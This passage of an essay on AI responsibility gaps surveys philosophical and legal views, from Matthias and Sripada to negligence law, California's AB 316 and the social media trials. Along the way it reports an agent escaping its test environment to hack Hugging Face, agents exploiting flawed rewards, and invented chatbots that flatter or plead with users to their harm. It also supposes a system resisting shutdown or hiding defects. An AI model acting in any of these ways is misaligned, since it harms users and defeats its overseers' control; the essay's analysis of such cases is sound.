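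1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while it operates, in response to its surroundings.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict or control, even in principle, what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does there.

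One of his examples is a group of elevators that use reinforcement learning to shorten waiting times. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle elevators should learn to wait there, then unlearn the habit afterwards. Suppose an elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait. The elevators learn by trial and error, so they cannot learn unless the maker allows some errors.

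Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines or face a responsibility gap. He thinks stopping is unrealistic, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks like running sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower. He ends by calling for some way to address the gap in moral practice and legislation.

The argument fits the elevators better than it fits most chatbots. The developer of a periodically retrained chatbot can test each checkpoint before release and withdraw it afterwards. The elevator maker lacks that control because the elevators may change their rules at any time. The two cases are more alike when the developer updates the chatbot every few hours, or when the chatbot adds to its own memory and nobody reviews the additions.

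Premise 3 also depends on how precisely a maker has to foresee an outcome. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge, saying that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors. But failure rates do seem relevant to blame. If a developer's tests show that one answer in a thousand flatters someone into a bad decision, the developer knows that a product with a million users will harm some of them, even if it can't tell which ones.

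In a footnote, Matthias allows that the maker might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, though he adds that there may have been no safe alternative. This exception covers many releases when a developer retrains its product every month, because each update is a new decision to release. The developer of a flattering chatbot also had an alternative, which was to give clicks less weight.

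Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. But Premise 1 does not hold for strict liability, so his argument works best when applied to blame.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias's position "fatalism" and say it covers only the culpability gap, one of four they identify. They place the other three in everyday moral accountability, the public accountability that officials owe, and active responsibility, and do not treat liability as a separate gap.

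Suppose a city's small-business office puts the flattering chatbot on its website. A resident shows it a weak business plan, it praises the plan, and she loses her savings. Everyone involved may have a legitimate excuse, a situation called a culpability gap. The engineer who raised the weight on clicks saw good test results, the official bought a well-reviewed product, and earlier users only clicked on answers they liked. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies and bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machines could learn. An ongoing reward process adds to the problem, because the chatbot may have changed since the official tried it out.

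If the resident asks the official why the chatbot praised her plan, he cannot tell her, and the engineers may have no explanation more specific than a large number of clicks. This is a gap in moral accountability, as when a doctor cannot explain an AI system's diagnosis to a patient. It can arise even with a model that never changes, since nobody can easily work out the reason for an answer from the model's weights. Retraining makes the gap worse if the developer has not kept the checkpoint that gave the answer.

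The office must also answer to the city's voters for the advice it gives. But engineers at a private company now decide what counts as good advice, and they may change their minds every month without telling the office. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention private contractors in some US states who could not or would not explain failures in systems that allocated welfare benefits. An ongoing reward process may widen this gap more than the other three, though the gap would not arise if the resident had used the chatbot privately.

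A gap in active responsibility arises before any harm occurs. The company's managers might think residents' welfare is the office's concern, while the office assumes the company has taken care of it. Reward training does not force them to think this way, and each update gives them another chance to notice the problem.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to worry about gaps in culpability. People who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. Angry people may also look for a scapegoat.

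### Whether the machine can be responsible

Matthias excuses the maker and the operator, but this leaves a responsibility gap only if the machine cannot be responsible either. He attributes the errors to the machine without asking whether it could deserve blame for them. In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that no agent built on reinforcement learning can be "truly" responsible for what it does. True responsibility in this sense seems close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* calls basic desert, in which someone really deserves praise or blame because of the control they had over their action.

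Sripada begins with a simple agent whose reward function gives it a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent might pick grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which actions lead to cheese. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese. It also cannot learn to prefer grapes, because learning means getting better at earning the reward, which doesn't change the reward function itself.

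The same applies if the choice is between good and bad actions. An agent with a bad reward function cannot knowingly and competently do good, and it cannot acquire a better reward function by learning. Sripada finds it intuitive that such an agent is not responsible for the bad things it does.

Sripada's argument does not need the more controversial assumptions behind older arguments for doubting moral responsibility. Peter van Inwagen's argument assumes that the distant past and the laws of nature together determine what people do, and Galen Strawson's assumes that people are responsible for their actions only if they are responsible for the desires they act on.

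Sripada considers several replies. Giving the agent a larger and more realistic world would not change its goals, and adding randomness would only make it less predictable. A higher-level reward function could let the agent choose between lower-level ones, but the agent could not choose the higher one. What an agent finds rewarding can also change with experience, as when someone becomes attached to the Detroit Lions football team by spending time with their father and friends. But the pleasures that lead to such attachments, in this case company and displays of athleticism, are set in advance.

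A more promising idea is to reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires, so that it has to work out what that is. Sripada replies that another agent might start with the aim of doing whatever its selfish interests require. That agent could conclude that deceiving people is wrong and still have no motive to stop.

The last reply compares aims to beliefs. In Bayesian learning, people who start with different degrees of belief will come to agree if they see enough evidence, provided that none of them starts completely certain. Perhaps agents with different reward functions would also converge on the right aims. Sripada answers that this comparison matches the wrong parts, because beliefs correspond to an agent's policy, which changes with learning, while the reward function corresponds to the fixed measure of accuracy used to judge beliefs.

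The conclusion that the machine is not responsible is the easiest step in this argument to reject. Someone who knowingly and skilfully harms people because he wants to harm them is normally clearly to blame, and few people would first ask whether he chose to want it. A philosopher who thinks the machine is not responsible needs some other reason to excuse it, such as that it does not understand what it is doing or cannot respond to moral criticism.

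### Whose aim the reward function is

Sripada also assumes that the reward function captures the agent's own aims, which is doubtful for a trained language model. Training may have given the model a different aim, as it did with the agent that went to the coin's old location. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, likewise notes that learned objectives can differ from the ones developers intended.

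Sripada could reply that this agent simply didn't know how to earn the reward, which the argument allows for. But that assumes the agent was still trying to earn it, and a policy whose training is over need not be trying to earn any reward. Sripada's description fits better when a model seems to pursue its score, as the o3 checkpoints described earlier often did.

Giving up this premise does not make the machine responsible, since it did not choose the aims it learned either. But it matters that people can change those aims. Sripada says only that the agent cannot revise its reward function through its own learning. The developer can revise it at the next update, including for moral reasons, for instance because a resident has lost her savings. In an ongoing reward process, employees who discuss what to reward next partly take the place of Sripada's higher-level reward function.

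Under this argument, therefore, the system is excused because it lacks a power that its developers have. One could try to excuse the developers in the same way, since Sripada considers it plausible, though still an open empirical question, that people are also reinforcement learning agents. But if people are such agents, nobody is truly responsible for anything, and harm done by AI is not a special case.

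A developer who can change the reward still may not know how the system will behave, so none of this refutes Matthias's claim about prediction. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the idea of a responsibility gap into two, one about knowledge and the other about control. The split could be useful in cases like the flattering chatbot, whose developer has a lot of control over the reward but much less knowledge of the results.

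### Why an update is not a sanction

Some philosophers think people can hold machines responsible. Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates no responsibility gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can take in new kinds of entity. On this view, people can sanction an AI system and correct the bad habits it has learned, for example by retraining a chatbot after complaints about its flattery.

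DeBardeleben's account of sanctions counts against this. A scientist who hides a failed check to make a simulation look successful knows, when deciding to do it, that they are risking their career. When engineers update a model, they change an artifact. The model had no career or reputation to lose, so no such risk could have influenced it when it acted. DeBardeleben accepts that updates are useful and that people learn from incidents, but says the consequences fall on the people and organisations around the system.

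One of DeBardeleben's examples is from July 2026. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each step. But OpenAI had instructed it to pursue advanced exploits, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben thinks that saying the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability.

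Developers might one day build a system that cares about its own future, so that penalties could deter it. DeBardeleben thinks this is possible in principle but not obviously safer. Such a system might resist being shut down, or hide its defects to keep its authority.

In a companion paper, *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Tigard concedes that these ways of holding machines responsible differ from the more robust responsibility people ascribe to one another. He also observes that governments fine companies, even though a company is unlikely to respond as a guilty person would. However, a fine can affect the decisions of managers who know about it in advance, whereas the chatbot has no expectations about its next update that could affect its behavior.

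The disagreement is partly about what "responsible" means. If an agent is responsible whenever people can correct its behaviour, then a chatbot is responsible. But this does not show that the chatbot deserves blame, and the resident who lost her savings may want someone to blame, or at least an apology from someone who means it.

### A theorem about sharing out responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to give the responsibility gap a mathematical form. They consider groups in which people and AI systems influence one another, and they ask when it is possible to divide responsibility for an outcome among the members. A legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms:

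- **Attributability:** A member can have a share only if their action affected the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** A member's share cannot exceed the probability they could have given the outcome, based on what they knew and did.
- **Non-vacuity:** At least one member must have a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem is about feedback loops that contain at least one person and one AI system. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so only they can share responsibility for them. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that when the AI systems are very independent, everyone in the loop is bad at predicting these outcomes. They score a system's independence by multiplying two values: how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. A diagnostic program with values of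 0.30 and 0.85 scores 0.255.

Let $\Lambda$ be the lowest score among the AI systems in the loop, and $n$ the number of members, human or artificial. By their reasoning, nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above $1-\Lambda$, so the shares add up to at most $n(1-\Lambda)$. Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible when

$$\Lambda > 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

In an invented trading system, the smallest loop has three members, so the threshold is about 0.67. When $\Lambda$ is 0.62, the shares can add up to as much as 1.14, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. When $\Lambda$ is 0.70, they can add up to at most 0.90, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. These totals include shares held by AI systems. If only people can be responsible and the loop has one person in it, that person's share is at most 0.30 when $\Lambda$ is 0.70.

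The theorem doesn't apply without such a loop, however independent the AI systems are. For example, it doesn't apply to a group of officials who review AI drafts before acting if their decisions do not feed back to the AI systems. An ongoing reward process does feed people's reactions back, but the theorem may still not cover it, because the model holds people's policies and the pattern of influence fixed during the period it analyses, and both can change over months of retraining.

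The proof of impossibility uses only attributability, the foreseeability bound and completeness. A critic would most naturally drop completeness. *Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) argues against treating responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. How responsible a person is depends on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. If two people push a car off a cliff together, neither can claim to be only half to blame because the other helped. Without completeness, the three members of the trading loop could each have a share of 0.30, because the shares would not need to add up to 1.

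Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that requiring a total below 1 only moves the threshold. This is true if responsibility is still a fixed total to be divided, only a smaller one, but the critic denies that there is a fixed total. They also point to joint and several liability, under which each defendant can owe the full amount for a harm they caused together. This supports their view that courts are reluctant to leave harm unassigned, but it also suggests that courts can assign responsibility without shares that add up to 1.

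The foreseeability bound is questionable too. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance that the gun goes off is one in six, but if the stranger dies, nobody would limit the blame to a sixth.

The limit of $1-\Lambda$ on foresight also looks doubtful for common outcomes. The proof sketch limits how much information a member has about the outcome, then applies the same limit to how probable the member can think it is. But if a chatbot flatters nine in ten people who show it a business plan, anyone who knows that figure can expect flattery with 90% confidence, however independent the chatbot is.

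The threshold also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten. Adding members therefore makes it easier to assign responsibility in full, the opposite of what one would expect from the problem of many hands.

### Whether a gap would matter

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but asks why they would be a problem. The usual worry is that if nobody is responsible, nobody is under pressure to prevent harm. Königs replies that a gap can plausibly arise only where the harm did not come from carelessness or malice. A negligent developer is still to blame, however autonomous its system, and so still has a reason to take care. Champagne quotes this argument to criticise it in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025).

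Champagne's main answer is that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is, so it makes no sense to accept that gaps exist without being troubled by them. This argument shows at most that a gap is bad to some degree. Königs could agree and still think a gap is a minor drawback worth accepting for a useful technology.

Champagne also argues that a truly autonomous machine breaks the causal link to its maker. If such a machine started murdering people, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. If the manufacturer had any input into a particular act, the machine was not truly autonomous. The flattering chatbot is not autonomous by this standard, because it began to flatter when its developer raised the weight on clicks. Champagne says that nobody has yet built robots that make their own decisions. His defence therefore applies to machines quite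 unlike those developers now train on rewards.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a related view, held by Simpson and Müller. When a bridge collapses even though everyone took reasonable care, society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if the technology reduces overall risk, minimises it for each person involved, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further, arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome.

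Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but they object that the comparison with bridges assumes the point in dispute, that people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges. This objection has some force for reward training, because engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear but have no comparable limit for how heavily to count clicks in the reward.

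Even if nobody is to blame, some people may still have to answer for what happened. Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver caused the death, and like all drivers he had a duty to guard against accidents. Kiener thinks this is enough to make him morally answerable. The child's parents may ask him to explain what happened, and he would disrespect them by dismissing it as bad luck. His answer could be short, perhaps only that he did his best and it was not enough. Showing that he took care would clear him of blame, but it would not help him under strict liability.

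These conditions could cover an AI system's engineers, testers, compliance staff and users, so Kiener speaks of an abundance of responsibility. The philosopher David Shoemaker rejects the starting point. He denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, reaches a conclusion similar to Kiener's by a different argument, holding that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm.

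If Kiener is right, the chatbot's developer would owe the resident an explanation of why it counted clicks and what it tested before the update. The developer could give that explanation even if it could not have foreseen what would happen to her.

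## The view that those who choose the reward must answer

Kiener asks the chatbot's developer for an explanation even if the developer did nothing wrong. Other writers reply to Matthias that the developer often did do something wrong. People chose the reward, the feedback, the tests and the release date, and they can make any of those choices carelessly, even though nobody chose the words that flattered the resident. An article on AIhub argues that explaining a failure by the system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from these decisions.

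*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences) gives an example of a bad choice of objective. US health systems used an algorithm to pick patients for extra care. Its designers meant no harm and wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but they chose the wrong proxy, training it to predict past healthcare costs. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

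### Hilbert's five layers

Hilbert argues that every machine learning system starts with an objective that somebody chose, and that the people who train, release, use and maintain the system add their own choices. He numbers these layers of choice from 0 to 4.

The table applies them to an invented case. A company runs a companion chatbot and retrains it every month with a reward for long conversations. The chatbot learns to plead with users who say goodnight. A lonely fifteen-year-old stays up talking to it night after night, drops his other friends and ends up in hospital.

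| Layer | Who acts, according to Hilbert | What they do in this case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and the developer | Reward every extra minute of conversation |
| 1. Training | The developer | Collect feedback from heavy users and set no penalty for pleading |
| 2. Deployment | The provider or deployer | Advertise to lonely people and leave out age checks |
| 3. Use | The user | Ask the chatbot to be his best friend |
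| 4. Continuing care | Users and operators | Receive complaints about lost sleep and change nothing |

Hilbert would grade each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and by what they knew or should have known. The boy wanted company and did not try to bypass any safeguard, so his share is small. An adult user who had disabled a working bedtime limit would bear a larger share.

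Nobody at the company wanted to put a child in hospital. Hilbert addresses this lack of intent by comparing a language model to a die. Someone who makes a die with the same number on every face knows what it will show, whereas the maker of a fair die chooses only the odds. Suppose a fair die does damage whenever the same number comes up five times in a row. The chance of this in five rolls is about 0.08% (Hilbert's figure of 0.01% is the chance for one particular number). If a million customers each roll such a die five times, the maker should expect about 770 to suffer damage. Hilbert thinks a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility to the customers.

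A developer who sets a reward is choosing how likely the system is to produce each of a very large number of possible behaviors. Retraining changes those probabilities every month, so a warning that was accurate for one checkpoint may be wrong for the next, and even an accurate warning would do little for a fifteen-year-old.

Hilbert draws the layers as a pipeline, but monthly retraining makes them a loop, because the boy's late-night messages at layer 3 become training data at layer 1. When the company reads the complaints at layer 4 and then runs the same training again, it is choosing the same objective again with more knowledge of its effects.

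Hilbert says the chain of human intentions would break only if a system replaced its own objective with one that didn't depend on any human choice. If another model supplies the reward, the chain gets longer but still leads back to people. This seems right, but it doesn't establish much, because the causes of a road accident also lead back to the person who designed the road.

He also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their ends. If the company gets its long conversations by making users dependent on the chatbot, then it arguably intends the dependence. But the boy's illness is a side effect, not a means. To hold the company responsible for it, Hilbert must also claim that harm of this kind was foreseeable, and he accepts that liability depends on this. So his argument relies mostly on the ordinary law of negligence.

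### When choosing a reward is negligent

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they caused through carelessness. Broadly, the person suing must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, and thereby caused them a foreseeable kind of harm.

A company that offers a product to the public will usually owe its users some duty of care, so the argument is more likely to be about breach. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

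$$B < PL$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of the loss.

Suppose the companion chatbot has a million users, and ten of them a year end up in hospital because of it, at a cost of $500,000 each. Halving the weight on conversation length would prevent six of the ten cases and cost the company $1.50 per user in lost revenue. $P$ is six in a million, so $PL$ is $3 per user, which is more than the precaution costs. By this test, the company is careless if it keeps the old weight.

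Courts seldom have such numbers, but a developer that regularly retrains its product is well placed to estimate some of them. It can train one checkpoint with the reward for length and another without it, and count how often each pleads, though it is harder to find out how often pleading puts someone in hospital.

A claimant can also point to what other developers have achieved. Hilbert reports that Grok 4 scored 0% on a child-safety benchmark covering emotional grooming and manipulation, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and the later GPT-5.4 scored 77%. Hilbert concludes that such differences reflect business choices, not limits of the technology. The 90% scores suggest that a safer design was available. The fall to 77% is weaker evidence of a choice, since retraining can change behaviour unintentionally.

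The company may have breached its duty by keeping the reward rather than by choosing it. At first it might reasonably have taken long conversations as a sign that people enjoyed the product, but that excuse weakens once complaints about lost sleep arrive. Each later update makes it harder for the company to explain why it kept the reward. Hilbert compares the company's position to that of the parents in a 2014 American cyberbullying case, who had a continuing duty to supervise their child after they learned of the child's harmful conduct online.

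### Hindsight and foreseeable harm

A harm looks more foreseeable after it happens. Before a release, a developer can think of hundreds of things that might go wrong, but a jury hears about the one that did. The usual reply is that jurors should judge the decision by what the developer knew or should have known when making it. They can look at test results, complaints, internal messages and published research from that time.

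Developers now have plenty of such warnings. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which more capable agents often exploited flaws in their reward, scoring higher on the proxy and lower on what people actually wanted. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, a developer could hardly call flattery a surprising result of rewarding approval. Companies also know something about their users. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates is about 630,000 people. That figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, but it does mean that OpenAI can't claim it didn't know it had vulnerable users.

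Liability then depends largely on how broadly a court describes the harm. The companion company could have foreseen that rewarding long conversations would make some users dependent, but it might not have foreseen that the chatbot would talk one of them out of taking his medicine. Hilbert would make companies liable for foreseeable categories of harm, but he doesn't settle how wide a category can be, and a wide enough one would make almost any harm foreseeable.

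Judging developers by what they knew could also tempt them to find out less. The "should have known" standard is meant to prevent this, because a company that ran no tests can still be held liable if a reasonable company would have run them. Better records would help too. Gilbert and colleagues have proposed Reward Reports, which are running records of what a system is optimized for, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute expects that these would make it easier to hold designers liable.

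### Tracing the harm back to a reward

The boy's family has to show that the reward led the chatbot to plead and that the pleading led to his illness.

The first link is hard to establish when the reward blends several signals. Suppose pleading gains 0.3 points from conversation length, 0.2 from thumbs-up clicks and 0.2 from subscription renewals, and loses 0.35 for its manipulative tone. The total is 0.35, so training favours pleading. If the company had left out any one of the three positive signals, the total would still have been positive. Under the ordinary test of causation, a defendant's act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, and each of the three managers who proposed a signal could say that the harm would have happened anyway.

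This defence doesn't help the company, because it chose the whole blend, and without the blend the chatbot wouldn't have pleaded. The defence matters more when separate companies contribute. One may have trained the original model to be agreeable, another may have added the reward for length, and a third may have given the chatbot its persona. Hilbert would divide responsibility according to how far each party's intentions shaped the output. Where nobody can separate the contributions, he would apply joint and several liability. He offers no formula for the shares, and it is not obvious how anyone would measure them.

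The second link raises a problem even if only one company is involved. In the earlier example, the precaution would have prevented six of the ten cases. If nothing else distinguishes the claimants, each has a 60% chance of being one of the six. That is enough in a civil case, where the claimant usually has to show that something is more likely than not. If the precaution would have prevented only four cases, it would still have been worth taking, since $PL$ would be $2 and $B$ $1.50. But each claimant's chance would be 40%, so all ten could lose, even though the company was careless and taking the precaution would have spared four of them. Evidence about individual claimants can change these odds. For example, the chat logs may show that the chatbot pleaded with this boy every night and hardly ever with another user.

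The company holds most of that evidence, along with the old checkpoints and the means to retrain the system without a given signal. Hilbert therefore proposes a rebuttable presumption. If a system caused a foreseeable kind of harm, the court would presume that the system was defective unless the company showed that it had taken adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

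### What companies can no longer argue

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in civil cases that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. But the statute doesn't make a company automatically liable, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* points out. The company can still raise defences based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

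AB 316 therefore deals with only part of Matthias's argument. The companion company can't argue in its defense that the chatbot acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have predicted what training would produce, which is close to Matthias's third premise. McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, reports that judges have so far done little to settle how older laws cover AI, and that it can be hard to show what a company knew or intended.

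A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada's rules did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

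*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues from the case that a reward function belongs to the institution that uses the system, so Air Canada should have reviewed the chatbot's objective before letting it make promises to customers. The tribunal ruled much more narrowly, on one inaccurate statement, and its reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot had learned to make it. The paper also uses "reward function" loosely, applying it even to the investment thesis behind a $45 billion portfolio.

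The idea of ownership suits a company that trains its own companion chatbot, but it applies less well to an airline or a city office that rents a model whose reward it can neither see nor change. Renters can still test the model, ask the supplier what it rewards, and insist on notice before an update. If they do none of these, it is fair to criticize them for relying on an objective they knew nothing about.

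### The social media trials

Lawsuits over social media are the nearest test of fault in choosing an objective. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood and said they had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers targeted infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the algorithmic amplification of content. They argued, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, that the companies deliberately engineered these features to maximize engagement at the expense of users' safety.

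The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed and operated their platforms negligently, and that they knew the platforms could harm minors but failed to warn users adequately. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The jurors were not unanimous.

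Causation was one of the main disputes. FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the defence alleged abuse by the claimant's parents and suggested that it had caused her troubles. The jury found that each social media company's negligence was a "substantial factor", a test that lets a claimant win even when other things contributed to the harm.

In June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. She found substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design features "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. This mattered because Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports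 that both companies have appealed. Meta says the claim is an improper way around Section 230 and the constitutional protection of speech.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) explains that this was the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). This case bears less directly on the choice of an objective, because it also concerned what Meta told the public.

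Most of the later cases have ended without a verdict. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the next individual claimants in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims. It also reports that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory and to change how its apps work for teenagers. Such settlements may change companies' behaviour, but developers can't learn from them which objectives a court would consider careless.

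The K.G.M. verdict supports the view that a company can be negligent in building a product to hold people's attention. Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in litigation over social media and AI, goes further and thinks courts are converging on his principle. But people designed infinite scroll and autoplay directly, and both do what their designers intended. A chatbot that pleads at bedtime learned to do so from a reward, so its developer has a better argument that it did not expect the behaviour. The algorithm that selects posts is more like the chatbot, but the verdict did not depend on that feature alone.

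The instruction to ignore content would also be harder to follow in a chatbot case, because the words themselves may do the harm. Section 230 is less of an obstacle there, since Hilbert considers it irrelevant when a model generates its own output. The dispute is then over whether that output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, Judge Conway said in 2025 that she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. Hilbert argues that a claim can target the reward, which is a design decision, instead of any particular sentence.

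### Blame inside the company

Hilbert writes that it takes a village to raise an AI and that everyone in the village has a duty of care. If everyone has this duty, the blame may fall on whoever is easiest to reach, such as the engineer who started the training run or the moderator who missed a complaint. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", since they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

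Civil law offers employees some protection, because employers are generally liable for wrongs their staff commit at work. In the K.G.M. trial, the jury found against two companies, and Meta's chief executive testified. For moral blame, it makes sense to look at who had the power to change the objective. An engineer whose bonus depended on making conversations 10% longer had less choice than the manager who set the target, but she would still be to blame for her own wrongdoing, such as hiding a bad test result.

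A company may also pay without anyone inside it being much affected. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) calls the $6 million award minuscule for companies worth trillions. The Common Dreams article suggests prosecuting executives whose systems commit crimes. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, doubts that a criminal case over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would succeed, because it would require the company or individual to have been at least reckless. Recklessness might be easier to show against a manager who read the complaints about the companion chatbot and left its reward unchanged.

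### Harm that careful people would also have caused

Suppose the companion company had given conversation length a low weight, checked users' ages, tested every checkpoint and acted on complaints. A few users might still have become dependent on the chatbot. Any who did would have no claim in negligence, because the company took reasonable care. In the example with ten hospital cases a year, four would have happened even with the precaution.

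The first people harmed by a new kind of AI failure are especially likely to go without compensation. Matthew Tokson, another law professor quoted by The Straits Times, says that a negligence inquiry into an AI agent's escape might find that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Calo adds that foreseeability should be easier to prove now that such incidents have begun. Each publicised failure raises the standard of care for later developers.

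A defender of this view can accept that result when assigning blame, since someone who took reasonable care did nothing wrong. It is a less satisfactory way to decide who bears the cost, because the company earned money from every conversation, including the ones that did harm, and its users had no say in the reward. Strict liability would make the company pay in these cases too.

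## The view that makers should pay without proof of fault

In 1944 the California Supreme Court ruled on the case of a waitress whose hand was injured by an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. One of the judges, Roger Traynor, argued that the bottler should pay whether or not it had been careless. An injury can ruin the person who suffers it, but a manufacturer can insure against such injuries and spread the cost among its customers by adding it to the price of every bottle. On this view, making a company pay doesn't imply that it did anything wrong.

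The same reasoning applies to the four hospital cases a year that the precaution would not have prevented in the companion chatbot example. The company profits from a product it chose to keep changing, so supporters of strict liability treat harms nobody foresaw as a cost of running the business. They can accept Matthias's claim about prediction because they are asking who should bear a loss rather than when blame is fair.

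### Comparisons with employees and animals

The law already makes some people pay for harm they did not do themselves. An employer, for example, can be liable for harm its staff cause, however carefully it chose and supervised them. A chatbot resembles staff in that the company directs its work, profits from it and shapes its habits through rewards, much as a shop shapes its sales staff's habits through commission. If the commission encourages pushy selling, it seems fair that the shop should pay for the results.

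The comparison between makers and employers fails because an employer normally pays only when an employee has done something wrong. If a delivery driver hits a child despite driving carefully, neither the driver nor the employer is liable in negligence. A chatbot has no duty of care, so it cannot breach one. A court could instead ask whether a careful human adviser would have given the same answer, but that brings back a test of carelessness.

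It can also be unclear who the employer is. When one firm lends a worker to another, courts look at who had the right to control how the work was done. If an airline rents a chatbot, the developer controls the reward and the airline writes the instructions, so each has part of that control.

A person harmed by an animal does not have to prove that the animal did wrong. Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a tiger pays for the harm it does even if the cage was sound. The keeper of a dog pays without proof of fault only if they knew that this particular dog was dangerous. The tiger rule suits a trained system in one respect, because the keeper chose to keep an animal whose behavior they cannot predict.

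But most users of most chatbots come to no harm, so a court would probably treat a chatbot more like a dog. The company would then pay only if it knew about the bad habit, and retraining makes it unclear what it would have to know. If last month's checkpoint pleaded with users and this month's has new weights, the company could argue that it knew only about the old model's habit. Liability for an animal also falls on its keeper, not its breeder, whereas a chatbot's developer can go on changing its behaviour after a deployer has taken it over. And animal law doesn't always make the person who profits pay. The German Civil Code lets a farmer escape liability for a working animal by showing due care, but it doesn't give pet owners the same defence.

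Product liability fits a trained system better. It makes the maker liable if the product was not safe enough, even if no one did wrong and the product had no known bad habit.

### A careful company and a harmful update

The figures in this example are invented. A company has an update ready that will earn it 0.6 million dollars after it has paid for every reasonable precaution. The update will still cause an expected 1 million dollars of harm to users. If $s$ is the share of that harm the company expects to pay for, its expected gain in millions is

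$$0.6 - s$$

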